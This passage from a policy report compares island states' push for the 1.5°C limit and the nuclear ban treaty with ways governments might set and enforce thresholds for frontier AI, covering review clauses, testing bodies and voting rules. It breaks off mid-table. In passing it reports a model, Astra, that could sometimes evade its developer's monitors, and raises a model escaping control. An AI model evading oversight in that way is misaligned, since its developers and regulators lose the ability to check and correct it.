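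When Nauru, Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands joined the treaty, they declared that they were not giving up their rights under other rules of international law. The International Court of Justice held in 2025 that the climate treaties do not displace those rules. So the islands lost less than the sentence might suggest, but they gave up the chance to build liability into the treaty.

An AI developer's home state might offer a similar exchange, accepting a strict but voluntary threshold in return for a waiver of liability. Claimants should be wary of such an offer, because the waiver would remove the restraint that liability provides when nobody enforces the threshold.

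### Where the limit stands in 2026

In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) compares the emissions cuts needed to keep the overshoot as small as possible with the cuts that countries have pledged, both relative to 2025 emissions.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut needed | 18% | 45% |
| Cut if countries fulfil their pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |

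The pledges would deliver between a quarter and a third of the necessary cut by 2035. Even with the full cut, warming would peak at about 1.7 to 1.8°C before falling. UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), gives this path a 66 percent chance of keeping the peak that low and about a 50 percent chance of bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. Governments that agree on a limit can therefore still disagree about how large a chance of missing it to accept.

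The average temperature in 2024 was more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level. The Paris limit refers to average warming over 20 to 30 years, so a single year above 1.5°C does not breach it (Climate Analytics, 2025). But scientists expect the long-term average to pass 1.5°C near the end of the decade, according to EconoTimes' *UNEP Says the World Can No Longer Avoid a 1.5°C Warming Overshoot* (2026).

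Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and national pledges to 2.6°C, as Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) had estimated 2.3 to 2.5°C for the pledges, and warned that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in January 2026 would add about 0.1°C.

Projected warming was much higher before Paris. At the 2025 climate summit, AOSIS and the African Group said that carrying out the agreement had reduced expected warming by a full degree, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). It's hard to know how much of that reduction came from the treaty, and harder to know how much came from the 1.5°C figure. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, partly because they became so cheap.

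Shortly before Paris, the Harvard economist Robert Stavins complained of "too much talk about goals" and wanted negotiators to work on stronger national pledges instead (Scientific American's *Has the Original U.N. Climate Goal Been Forgotten?*). The size of the remaining gap suggests he had a point. But UNEP can measure that gap only because governments agreed on a goal, and AOSIS uses the measurement every year to ask for more.

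The consensus rule now makes further progress difficult. At the November 2026 summit in Antalya, Türkiye, governments failed to agree on the main political text. The European Union had insisted that the text mention moving away from fossil fuels, and Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU's tactics for the failure. They write for the Third World Network, which is sympathetic to developing countries' positions. Several unfinished items passed automatically to the next summit's agenda, including one on how members should take decisions.

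AOSIS can't easily use a review to change the limit again. Governments held a second review from 2020 to 2022, but agreed beforehand that it would not redefine the goal. This prevented anyone from using it to relax the 1.5°C limit, or the islands from using it to seek a lower one. Since 2024 the treaty's members have been discussing whether to continue the reviews. Chris Stokes, an ice-sheet scientist whose research supports a limit of 1°C, suggested to JURIST in *‘Every fraction of a degree matters’* that the periodic review might offer a way to consider that limit. He noted that climate law is not his field.

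### What carries over to AI

Some of the conditions that helped AOSIS also exist for frontier AI, at least in part.

| Condition | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure | Average global temperature | None, since companies define their own thresholds |
| Public data | Temperature records from many countries | Developers hold most of the evidence |
| Existing treaty | Nearly universal, with a duty to prevent danger | None on catastrophic risk |
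| Scientific panel | The IPCC, founded in 1988 | The UN's new AI panel |
| Moral standing | Some countries could become uninhabitable | Many countries bear a risk that they did not choose, but no group is so clearly in greater danger |
| Large allies | The European Union and, at times, the United States | Germany, Canada and other signatories of the Call for Control, but neither main home state |

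The missing treaty is the largest difference. AOSIS could insist on a review because the large emitters had already promised to prevent dangerous warming and had to attend the meetings. Nobody has a comparable hold on the United States or China over AI. Governments could write a treaty without them, as supporters of the nuclear ban did with the states that have nuclear weapons, or they could add a review clause to a weaker text that both might sign. The clause could read:

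> Governments take note of the thresholds that developers have published. By the end of 2028, they will consider stricter ones, including a limit of 5 percentage points on how much a model may raise the success rate in a standard biological weapons trial. They will begin this review earlier if a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed one of the developer's own thresholds.

Like the Cancún clause, this one mentions a stricter figure, sets a deadline and allows the limit only to be tightened. It also needs the early trigger, because a model can be released within weeks of the first warning, as Astra was. Its first sentence concedes some official recognition to the companies' thresholds, but AOSIS conceded more in Cancún, where it accepted 2°C as the official goal.

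An expert dialogue would be easier to copy than a treaty, and it would suit foreign ministries with few AI specialists. The UN's AI panel could invite scientists from the companies to answer governments' questions in public. A Kenyan delegate could read out OpenAI's disclosure that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to, then ask an OpenAI researcher to confirm it and say how often it happened. The companies could refuse to come, but other governments would notice.

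The "defence line" argument is also useful to a claimant. Nobody can identify a perfectly safe level of AI capability, so a government that had to prove one would always lose. It could more realistically argue that a lower risk is better and ask what would be lost by reducing it. Developers could fairly reply that delay causes losses too, but they would then have to document them.

Governments should choose carefully what a limit measures. Temperature is easy to check, but the rising seas that the islands fear most will continue long after temperatures stabilise. *The Paris Agreement and climate justice* argues that a temperature goal for 2100 therefore captures the risk to islands poorly. A single AI measure could have a similar gap. For example, a limit on help with biological weapons would do nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control.

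Jason Lowe, of Britain's Hadley Centre for climate research, suggested to the expert dialogue that governments set several limits, each with its own probability. They might aim for a 50 percent chance of staying below 2°C and a 90 percent chance of staying below 4°C. For AI, governments could similarly accept a 1 percent risk of an accident that kills a thousand people, but only a far smaller risk of one that kills a million.

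A loose promise is also less useful for AI than for the climate. Countries that miss 1.5°C by 0.2 degrees still avoid much of the damage they would suffer at 2.5°C, have time to make new pledges, and may be able to bring the temperature back down. After a sudden AI catastrophe, governments could not undo the harm by returning to the threshold later.

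## Making a treaty without the powers it targets: the nuclear ban

The island states changed the warming limit inside a treaty that the large emitters had already joined. States without nuclear weapons tried for decades to get something similar from the nine countries that have them, and eventually made a treaty without those countries. In July 2017, 122 governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which now has 75 members. The nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals regardless.

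The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as the five nuclear-weapon states. It commits its members to negotiate on disarmament in good faith but sets no deadline, and in 2010 the world still had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads.

### A different question

States with nuclear weapons preferred to discuss them in terms of strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power expects to gain by attacking first because its victim could still retaliate. Most experts on strategic stability worked in those states and usually gave reasons to keep the weapons. Diplomats from states without them, such as Mexico and Austria, had little standing in that debate.

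The NPT's members hold a review conference about every five years. At the 2010 conference, encouraged by Switzerland and the Red Cross, they expressed deep concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons, and this gave critics another subject to discuss. The conference worked by consensus, so all five recognised possessors had accepted these words, probably thinking them harmless.

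Norway then invited every government to a conference in Oslo in March 2013 on what a nuclear explosion does to people. Delegates from 127 states heard from doctors, scientists and relief agencies. Norway concluded in its summary that no state or international body was likely to be able to give the victims adequate help. This finding did not depend on how likely a nuclear war was. Norway had moved the debate from *p*, the probability of a catastrophe in the earlier calculation, to *h*, the harm it would do. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states stayed away and called the conference a distraction.

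Mexico held a second conference in Nayarit in February 2014, which 146 states attended. Its chair argued that governments have usually outlawed a type of weapon before eliminating it, and called for a binding treaty. In December, 158 states came to a third conference in Vienna, including the United States and Britain for the first time.

The states in Vienna would never have agreed on a ban, so Austria made a pledge in its own name to help "fill the legal gap". The gap was that treaties banned biological and chemical weapons outright, but not nuclear weapons. Other governments could join the pledge one at a time, so its opponents could not block it. Eventually 127 states endorsed it, and it became known as the Humanitarian Pledge.

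Norway did not support the nuclear ban treaty. *Regional socialization and disarmament preferences* (2024), a study of the treaty's supporters, notes that the shift from discussing the harm nuclear weapons cause to seeking a ban alienated many Western middle powers, including Norway. As a member of NATO, Norway relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence.

### Leaving the consensus rule

The usual place to negotiate a disarmament treaty is the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Its 65 members include all nine nuclear-armed states, and any member can block a decision. It has not produced a treaty since the 1990s. NPT review conferences also need consensus. They failed to agree on a final document in 2015 and 2022, and UN News' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026) reports that another four weeks of talks ended the same way in May 2026.

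The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, or by two-thirds on important questions. In December 2016 it voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to negotiate a ban under those rules. The United States had urged its NATO allies to vote against this and to stay away from any talks. Nearly all stayed away. The Dutch government attended because its parliament had told it to, according to *Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?* (Mathy, 2023).

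The negotiations took just over four weeks, spread across March, June and July 2017. The final vote was 122 to 1, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. Under a consensus rule, the Dutch objection could have blocked the treaty even with every nuclear-armed state absent, unless the chair had overruled it as the Mexican chair overruled Bolivia in Cancún.

The rule for entry into force mattered as much as the voting rule. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests shows why.

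| Text | Who could block it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1996 | Any member of the Geneva conference, and later any of 44 named states | India blocked it in Geneva. The General Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, but it is still not in force |
| NPT review documents, 2015, 2022 and 2026 | Any NPT member | No agreement |
| Nuclear ban, 2017 | A large minority of the states taking part | In force since January 2021, without any possessor state |

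The test ban has 178 parties, far more than the nuclear ban. But it cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. The nuclear ban needed ratification by any 50 states. Honduras became the fiftieth on 24 October 2020, and the treaty took effect 90 days later, on 22 January 2021.

Majority voting gave states without nuclear weapons a strong text, but it also removed nuclear-armed states' main reason to attend. A nuclear-armed state joins consensus talks so that it can block proposals it opposes. Here it would have lost every important vote, and its presence would have given the treaty some authority. The change of forum therefore produced a treaty, but made it almost certain to bind only states without nuclear weapons.

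### Members and the first review

The treaty prohibits its members from developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. They also cannot host another country's weapons or help anyone do what the treaty forbids. A country that has nuclear weapons can join if it agrees to destroy them by a deadline. The text, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), leaves members to choose later who would verify the destruction.

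By December 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, together slightly more than half of the 197 states that could join. Growth has slowed. *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026*, a yearly survey by Norwegian People's Aid, which supports the treaty, counted one new party in 2025, Ghana, and named four signatories that were reportedly close to ratifying. Only Tonga, which was not among the four, has become a party since.

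Support differs greatly between regions. All 54 African states have joined, signed or voted for the treaty at the UN, while 33 of Europe's 47 states oppose it. Most of the opponents are "umbrella states", which have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's. None of the 33 umbrella states worldwide has joined.

The treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They agreed by consensus on a declaration and nine decisions, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). In the declaration, they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports. They also set up a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but postponed creating a trust fund to pay for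 it.

All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the UN conference, although 46 other states outside the treaty sent observers. The treaty's members called on the nuclear-armed states to keep nuclear weapons under human control and warned about AI in nuclear command systems, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel.

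### Looking for an effect

The treaty has not reduced the number of usable weapons. Norwegian People's Aid estimates that the nuclear-armed states had 9,272 warheads available for military use in 2017 and 9,745 at the start of 2026, an increase of 5 percent. The world's total stock fell slightly in 2025, to 12,187, but only because Russia and the United States dismantled some warheads they had already retired. The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI reports in its yearly assessment, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), that all nine nuclear-armed states are upgrading their arsenals. In March 2026 France announced its first increase in warheads in decades.

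These numbers rule out any large effect from the treaty so far, but it may have had a smaller one. Nobody knows how large the arsenals would be without it, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's build-up would have pushed the numbers up in any case.

Supporters reply that the treaty works more slowly, by making nuclear weapons shameful. Don't Bank on the Bomb, a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons, argues that bans on landmines and cluster munitions changed policies even in countries that did not sign them. If the nuclear ban is having the same effect, investors, diplomats and allied governments should be acting differently.

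Investor behaviour is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect than it first appears. Banks, pension funds and other institutions with at least $4.7 trillion in assets refuse to finance companies that make nuclear weapons, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *After five years what impact has the nuclear ban treaty had*. Some of them made that choice long before 2017. Norway's state pension fund, for example, was already excluding such companies in the 2000s. Selling shares in a manufacturer also doesn't cancel any orders, because governments pay for the missiles.

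The evidence from diplomacy is mixed. In June 2022 the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats, and that November the leaders of the G20, which includes six nuclear-armed states, called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Campaigners connect the two statements, though Russia's threats over Ukraine gave the G20 a separate reason to make its statement. At the 2026 NPT review, the last draft referred to the human and environmental effects of nuclear testing, which the news agency IPS described as a first. The conference never adopted the draft, which said little about the ban treaty.

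Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), suggested that the New York conference had influenced two nuclear-armed states. Britain opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before it began, and France expanded its compensation for test victims while it was under way. The timing is consistent with this, but veterans and victims had been campaigning in both countries for many years. Even if Parke is right, neither step changed how many weapons the two countries keep.

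The behaviour of American allies is the clearest evidence against the stigma argument. Some umbrella states attended the treaty's first two meetings as observers, but none of those that oppose the treaty attended the third, in March 2025. Politicians and commentators in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea have been discussing more openly whether their countries should have their own nuclear weapons.

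### Studies of who joins and why

Mathy tested whether pressure from neighbours makes states commit to the treaty. She sorted 197 states into 14 regional groups and measured the share of each state's neighbours that had signed before the treaty took effect. Nine of Jamaica's twelve neighbours had, for example. States with a higher share were significantly more likely to commit, but the effect appeared only among states that had already joined other agreements against nuclear weapons and did not think the ban would weaken their security. Neighbours may also sign because they share the same reasons, not because they influence one another, and a correlation can't fully separate the two explanations.

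*Regional socialization and disarmament preferences* looked at differences among the treaty's supporters. It analysed the speeches governments gave at the 2022 and 2023 meetings, using a program that places speakers on a line according to their choice of words. States that treat disarmament mainly as a security problem were towards one end, and states that treat it as a humanitarian one were towards the other. Membership of a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone, especially the Latin American or African one, affected a state's position on that line. States that agree on a total ban can therefore still disagree about its purpose.

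The same study summarises surveys showing that Americans and the Dutch are divided over joining the treaty, while the Japanese strongly favour it and hardly change their minds when they hear the arguments against it. Japan's government still opposes the treaty.

None of this research found an effect on a possessor's arsenal. The treaty's measurable influence is on states that had little to give up.

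*Do weapons prohibitions work?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the nuclear ban treaty with the older bans on biological and chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. It suggests that if the nuclear ban follows the same path, it could strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons and even reduce their production. But stigma can weaken. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, because they feared Russia.

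### The critics' case

Critics say the treaty divides countries without constraining any arsenal. They argue that it weakens the NPT, which binds the five recognised nuclear powers, by giving frustrated members a rival treaty to support. They also think it ignores the threats that make governments want nuclear weapons.

The French military research institute IRSEM has published two further objections. *Towards the Prohibition of Nuclear Arms?* (2017) argues that nuclear weapons deter attacks because their effects are catastrophic. On this view, a very large *h* keeps *p* small, so the Oslo conference described only half of the problem. *The TPNW enters into force* objects that ICAN stigmatises only some of the states that rely on deterrence. A campaign can embarrass the French or British government through voters and newspapers much more easily than it can embarrass the North Korean government.

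Supporters of the ban answer that the NPT's members were quarrelling long before it. The 2015 review failed over a proposed weapons-free zone in the Middle East, and Russia blocked the 2022 document over its wording on a Ukrainian nuclear power station. No country has left the NPT to rely on the ban instead. There is therefore little evidence that the ban damages the NPT, and about as little that it reduces arsenals.

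Supporters have a weaker answer to the charge that the treaty constrains nobody, which is that it is meant to stigmatise nuclear weapons, not to remove them directly. That may be true, but it makes the treaty hard to test, since no increase in warheads could then count against it. A fairer test would be whether any state protected by an ally's nuclear weapons gives up that protection and joins. None has done so in the more than five years the treaty has been in force.

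The Strategist's *Nuclear norms and the UN ban treaty* makes the legal argument that the ban removes the justification the NPT seemed to give the five possessors for keeping their weapons. But a treaty binds only its members, and even a new customary rule would not bind states that objected from the start. The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the vote that they would never join.

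### What an AI ban could copy

States without frontier developers could follow most of the same steps. They could hold conferences on what an engineered pandemic would do to their hospitals, issue a pledge that others can join one by one, and then ask the General Assembly to open negotiations. There may be enough votes, at least for a narrow text. The Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command systems received 118 votes in favor, nearly as many as the ban treaty.

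It would also help to ask whether countries could cope with a catastrophe rather than how likely one is. A health minister in Kenya can say how many intensive care beds she has, even if she cannot say how likely OpenAI's next model is to contribute to a pandemic. Nuclear powers can reply that the danger of their weapons keeps people safe, an argument that AI developers would find harder to make. Developers could still argue that the same models help to develop vaccines and repair software, which would return the debate to who benefits.

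But the nuclear campaign had survivors of Hiroshima and of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests who could describe what had happened to them. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so an AI campaign would have to rely on simulations and on smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. It would also start with a smaller network. Mathy credits ICAN with 650 partner organisations in more than 100 countries, compared with the 90 organisations behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

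American allies could be a bigger problem. Twelve of the 20 countries on the original list for the Call for Control of frontier AI rely on American nuclear protection, and only three of the 20 (Ireland, Kazakhstan and South Africa) have joined the nuclear ban. Norway, which helped launch the Call, dropped out of the humanitarian campaign against nuclear weapons when the campaign's goal became a ban. If Washington treated an AI ban as an unfriendly act, Norway and the other eleven might leave, and the treaty would lose most of the rich countries now asking for limits.

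A treaty without the home states of frontier AI developers would not restrain those developers, but it would make it harder for the home states to claim that other states had consented to the risk.

Members of an AI treaty would also give up more than members of the nuclear ban. A Kenyan hospital loses nothing when Kenya renounces nuclear weapons, and the NPT had already promised its members peaceful nuclear energy. But an AI model that crosses a prohibited threshold might also be the best one for diagnosing tuberculosis. A treaty that prohibited only the development of such models would forbid something none of its members could do. If it also prohibited their use, members would lose real benefits while the United States and China kept them. Governments that signed the nuclear ban within months might hesitate for years before joining a treaty that prohibited use.

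The hardest difference between the nuclear ban and an AI treaty is timing. Nuclear weapons had existed for 72 years by 2017, so everyone knew what they were. An AI treaty would have to prohibit some abilities before any model had them, with the advantage that nobody yet depends on what it forbids. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before armies had deployed them on any scale, and all five recognised nuclear powers later joined. But those governments could describe such a laser precisely, and nobody can do that for every dangerous thing a future model might do.

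Negotiators could partly solve this by prohibiting any model that exceeds the 5-point limit in the biological weapons trial, since a test can apply to models that do not exist yet. The treaty could also include an annex that members can extend to cover dangers that nobody has listed. The Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants began in 2001 with twelve chemicals, and its members have since added more than twenty.

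States without frontier AI developers would have to work much faster than the nuclear campaign did. Nearly eight years passed between the Oslo conference and the day the ban took effect. Nearly eight years before Astra's release, OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-2, an early model whose output often became incoherent within a few paragraphs.

The nuclear treaty's members could also postpone choosing an inspector, because they will not need one until a possessor decides to disarm. An AI treaty that restricted use would need one from the start. Each time a developer released a model, someone would have to decide whether it had crossed a prohibited threshold. Otherwise, the Kenyan hospital would not know whether it could use the model.

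## Designing a body that shares the decision

In the Astra case, OpenAI set the threshold, tested the model, declared that the model had crossed it and decided what to do next. A shared body would not have to take over all four tasks, because governments could give each one to a different institution. But a state that asks only for "a seat" may end up drafting proposals while a home state still makes the decisions that matter. The Call for Control left this division of powers open.

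### Five powers

Authority over a threshold consists of at least five powers, and each requires different knowledge.

| Power | What its holder needs to know | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a threshold | The danger in general terms, and a way to measure it | Any state, or a scientific panel |
| Adopting it | The same, plus the likely cost of delaying models | All member states |
| Testing a model | The test tasks, the best tricks for getting round safeguards, and the model itself | A few vetted specialists |
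| Declaring a threshold crossed | The result, its margin of error, and whether the testers followed the rules | A technical panel that reports to all members |
| Ordering a response | The declaration, and the options for making the model safer | A board of states |

Only testing requires dangerous details, so delegates can argue in public over whether a model may raise the success rate in a biological weapons trial by 2 or 5 percentage points without seeing any of the tasks. Board members at the International Atomic Energy Agency can already vote on whether a country has broken the rules without learning how to enrich uranium. The agency's inspectors report violations to the director general, who passes the report to the board, which is made up of states. Its staff may not reveal industrial secrets that they learn on the job.

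*Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests that AI companies publish "governance information rather than capability information", including a register of their decisions. Every government could then learn who approved a release and on what grounds, without seeing the test tasks.

Even a verdict without supporting details reveals which company has a model worth stealing. The first notice to governments could therefore give only the type of danger, and the developer could be named once it has secured the model.

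To make secret tests easier to trust, Kenya could help choose the testers, or place a vetted Kenyan biologist among them. Members could also have two institutes in different regions test each model. Suppose each institute misses 10 percent of crossings and raises a false alarm over 10 percent of safe models, and their errors are independent. If one alarm is enough to stop a release, the pair will miss only 1 percent of crossings but wrongly stop 19 percent of safe models. If both institutes must raise an alarm, they will miss 19 percent of crossings and wrongly stop 1 percent of safe models.

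A sensible rule would let either institute trigger a short hold, because a mistaken hold does little harm, but require both to agree before anyone declares that a threshold has been crossed. Their errors would overlap, though, because both would probably miss the same new trick for evading safeguards.

Some of these powers will be easier to share than others. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student project at Geneva's Graduate Institute. They concluded that governments could most easily cooperate on incident reports, shared risk categories and training, because these don't require anyone to reveal sensitive details. That would help states propose thresholds but give them no power to enforce them. The experts also trusted companies less than any other group, mainly because of their profit motive and secrecy, which is a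 reason not to leave the testing to developers.

### Who can block a decision

A seat gives a state little influence if a few other members can block every decision. The table shows how much voting rules vary across four existing bodies. Its last column assumes that every member votes.

| Body | Seats | Needed for a decision | Smallest group that can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors | 13 for leaders in nuclear technology, 22 elected | A simple majority, for most decisions | 18 of 35 |
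| Montreal Protocol fund | 7 for developing countries, 7 for the rest | Two-thirds overall, and a majority of each bloc | 4 from one bloc, or any 5 |
| Global Environment Facility (GEF) | 16 for developing countries, 14 for developed ones, 2 for economies in transition | In a formal vote, 60% of member countries and 60% of contributions | Just over 40% by either measure |
| International Seabed Authority Council | 36, divided among interest groups | Two-thirds, unless most of any one chamber objects | 3 from a chamber of four |

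Each year the outgoing IAEA Board picks the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology for the new Board. If any of eight world regions has no state among the ten, the outgoing Board adds that region's most advanced member. All the agency's members elect the rest of the new Board by region. If an AI body copied this rule, the United States and China would always have seats but no veto, and at least one African state would always sit on the board.

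The IAEA Board, however, can impose only mild penalties itself. It can cut off the agency's help, ask for the return of nuclear materials and recommend suspending a country's membership rights. It also reports violations to the UN Security Council, which has much stronger powers. If the AI body relied on the Security Council too, the United States and China would regain their vetoes when a decision had to be enforced.

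The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its fund helps developing countries pay for the change. The fund's committee has seven members from donor countries and seven from recipient countries. It seeks consensus before it votes. If it votes, a proposal needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority in each bloc. UNEP's *Executive Committee* describes this two-bloc rule as ensuring that "neither donors nor recipients dominate". When all 14 members vote, the requirement for a majority in each bloc changes the outcome only if all seven members of one bloc and three from the other are in favour. The proposal then has the ten votes needed for a two-thirds majority, but it fails because four of the seven members of the second bloc oppose it.

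This rule would work differently for AI if one bloc contained only the two main home states, the United States and China. A majority of two is two, so either could block any decision. A claimant that wants to follow the ozone model should ask for a larger bloc that includes states with smaller AI developers or important chip industries. The United States would probably resist, since it would lose its veto.

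The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for environmental projects in poorer countries. According to IISD's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025), it originally used the World Bank's voting system, which gave more votes to countries with more capital in the Bank. Developing countries demanded a more democratic system, and in 1994 the GEF became a separate institution with its own rules. Each of its 32 council members represents a group of countries (GEF's *Rules of Procedure* (2024)). The council usually decides by consensus, but the formal voting rule still matters because members know who would win if someone called a vote.

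In an AI version, each state's voting power would depend on what counted as a contribution. Companies from the two main home states together control more than 90 percent of AI data-centre capacity, so if votes followed capacity, at least one of those states would have more than 45 percent and could block any decision alone. Norway, Germany and other middle powers could buy enough votes to influence decisions if votes instead followed payments towards the cost of testing.

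The Seabed Authority gives special protection to the states with the most money at stake. The largest consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in mining and the main land-based exporters each have a chamber of four seats, and the developing countries elected to the remaining seats form another. A majority in any chamber can block a decision, so three exporters can stop one that the other 33 members support. An AI body could have one chamber for home states and another for the states most exposed to a catastrophe, but governments would find it hard to agree on which states are most exposed.

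A powerful state may decline a seat reserved for it. The 1994 agreement on seabed mining set aside a seat among the consumer countries for the United States, which has still not joined.

### Changing the rules later

Governments sometimes accept a poor seating rule in the hope of improving it later. The IAEA's history suggests that they may wait for decades.

Mayhew's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026) traces the argument over the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board back to the negotiations of 1956. India warned that if a few industrialised countries dominated the Board, they would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before. Belgium wanted guaranteed representation for countries that produced nuclear raw materials, although its uranium came from the Congo, then its colony. Today the Democratic Republic of Congo could use Belgium's argument to claim a seat on an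 AI body as a supplier of cobalt.

Members later found it much easier to add a seat for a technological leader than to add seats for everyone else. The amendment they adopted in 1984 to make room for China took effect in 1990, but the one they adopted in 1999 to enlarge the Board still has not. Two-thirds of the agency's members must accept it, and by 2025 only 68 of the necessary 120 had done so. The target rises as more countries join, and was 96 in 2007. Fewer than two countries a year have accepted the amendment. At that rate, the remaining 52 acceptances would take more than 26 years, even if no other country joined the agency.

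Twelve members cannot stand for election because they belong to no regional group and no group has to admit them. Kazakhstan tried to join one for more than thirty years, and got into the Far East group only after it threatened to compete with the Philippines for a seat in 2025. The founders of an AI body could avoid this by assigning every member to a region in the original text and letting new members choose one when they join.

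Thresholds need to change much faster than seating rules. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, by a two-bloc vote if necessary. The change then binds every member without new ratification, normally after six months. An AI treaty could likewise put the seating rules in its main text and the thresholds in an annex that members can adjust by vote. But even six months would be too slow for a model like Astra.

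*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let the head of its technical body change the limits on training immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council approved it.

### Designs for AI

Ho and colleagues divide the work between four possible institutions. One would assess the evidence, and another would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The other two would spread access to AI and carry out safety research. Keeping access separate would help claimants, though the four models do not make this obvious. A home state would find it harder to offer chips in return for a loose threshold if one institution's delegates handled chips and another's handled thresholds.

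*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. The organization would check whether a country had adopted the agreed standards and could enforce them, and leave that country's own regulator to deal with its developers. Member states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export chips there. To keep its own certificate, a country might have to write these trade bans into law, so that violators would be punished by default unless someone made the political effort to excuse them.

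Much of this is borrowed from aviation and shipping, where UN agencies audit countries, and other governments decide whether to admit those countries' planes and ships. A government can also act without waiting for an audit. In 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after an airliner crashed on a flight from there.

Leaving national regulators to oversee companies partly guards against leaks. Trager and colleagues note that some states are thought to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. An AI inspector could pick up training methods, and hackers could steal the organisation's stored test data. A country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies as a service, which would make membership cheaper for small states.

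The organisation's board would include states with and without frontier developers, along with technical experts and civil society. Trager and colleagues suggest giving countries with advanced AI industries more influence, since they might otherwise refuse to join. The possible methods they mention include permanent seats, votes weighted by economic output, and consensus, which seems equal but tends to favour powerful states in practice.

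Another approach is a framework convention, a broad treaty that states supplement later with specific protocols. Governments did this for the ozone layer. They adopted a general convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. For AI, a first protocol could cover biological weapons and a later one cyberattack, so disagreement over one danger would not delay action on the other. But a state can join the convention without joining the protocols. The United States joined the 1992 climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set emissions targets for rich countries.

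Camelli and de Mooij's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* contains the closest design from 2026, a single UN framework with six annexes. One annex would create a common way to test frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. As outlined, it would determine what developers must reveal but not when they must stop. The plan also depends on the UN's Global Dialogue, which governments set up for discussion rather than negotiation, with no new money from the UN's regular budget.

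In September, Costa Rica's technology minister Paula Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, called for developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. That would create a common test and threshold, but governments would still have to decide who could stop a company that failed.

Regional institutes could do some of the testing. Southeast Asian governments have set up an AI Safety Network, and Camelli and de Mooij want regional hubs that would share computing power and skills. They report that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub, so most governments could not run a serious test alone. But a regional institute could test an American model only if the company or the US government gave it access. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said in New Delhi in February that standards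 exist only on paper without an agency to enforce them (Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026)).

Technology limits all of these designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several proposals, including an agency modelled on the IAEA, and finds that they depend on tools that are not yet reliable enough, such as chips that record how much computing a company has done. A body would need these tools to discover a model that a company had hidden, but not to test one that the company handed over.

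### One crossing under three designs

Suppose an American company has an unreleased model, and a licensed evaluator runs the biological weapons trial with 1,000 people in each group. Five percent of participants succeed with only the internet, and 14 percent succeed with the model. The difference is 9 points, give or take 2.5, so the model is clearly over the 5-point limit.

The table applies this result to three bodies: Trager and colleagues' certifying organisation; the council in the draft superintelligence treaty, which would initially have only two members, the United States and China; and a hypothetical board with the ozone fund's voting rule and regional testing institutes. The 30-day limit comes from the draft treaty, but the other deadlines and the certifying organisation's two-thirds majority are assumptions.

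| | Certifying organisation | US–China council | Two-bloc board |
|---|---|---|---|
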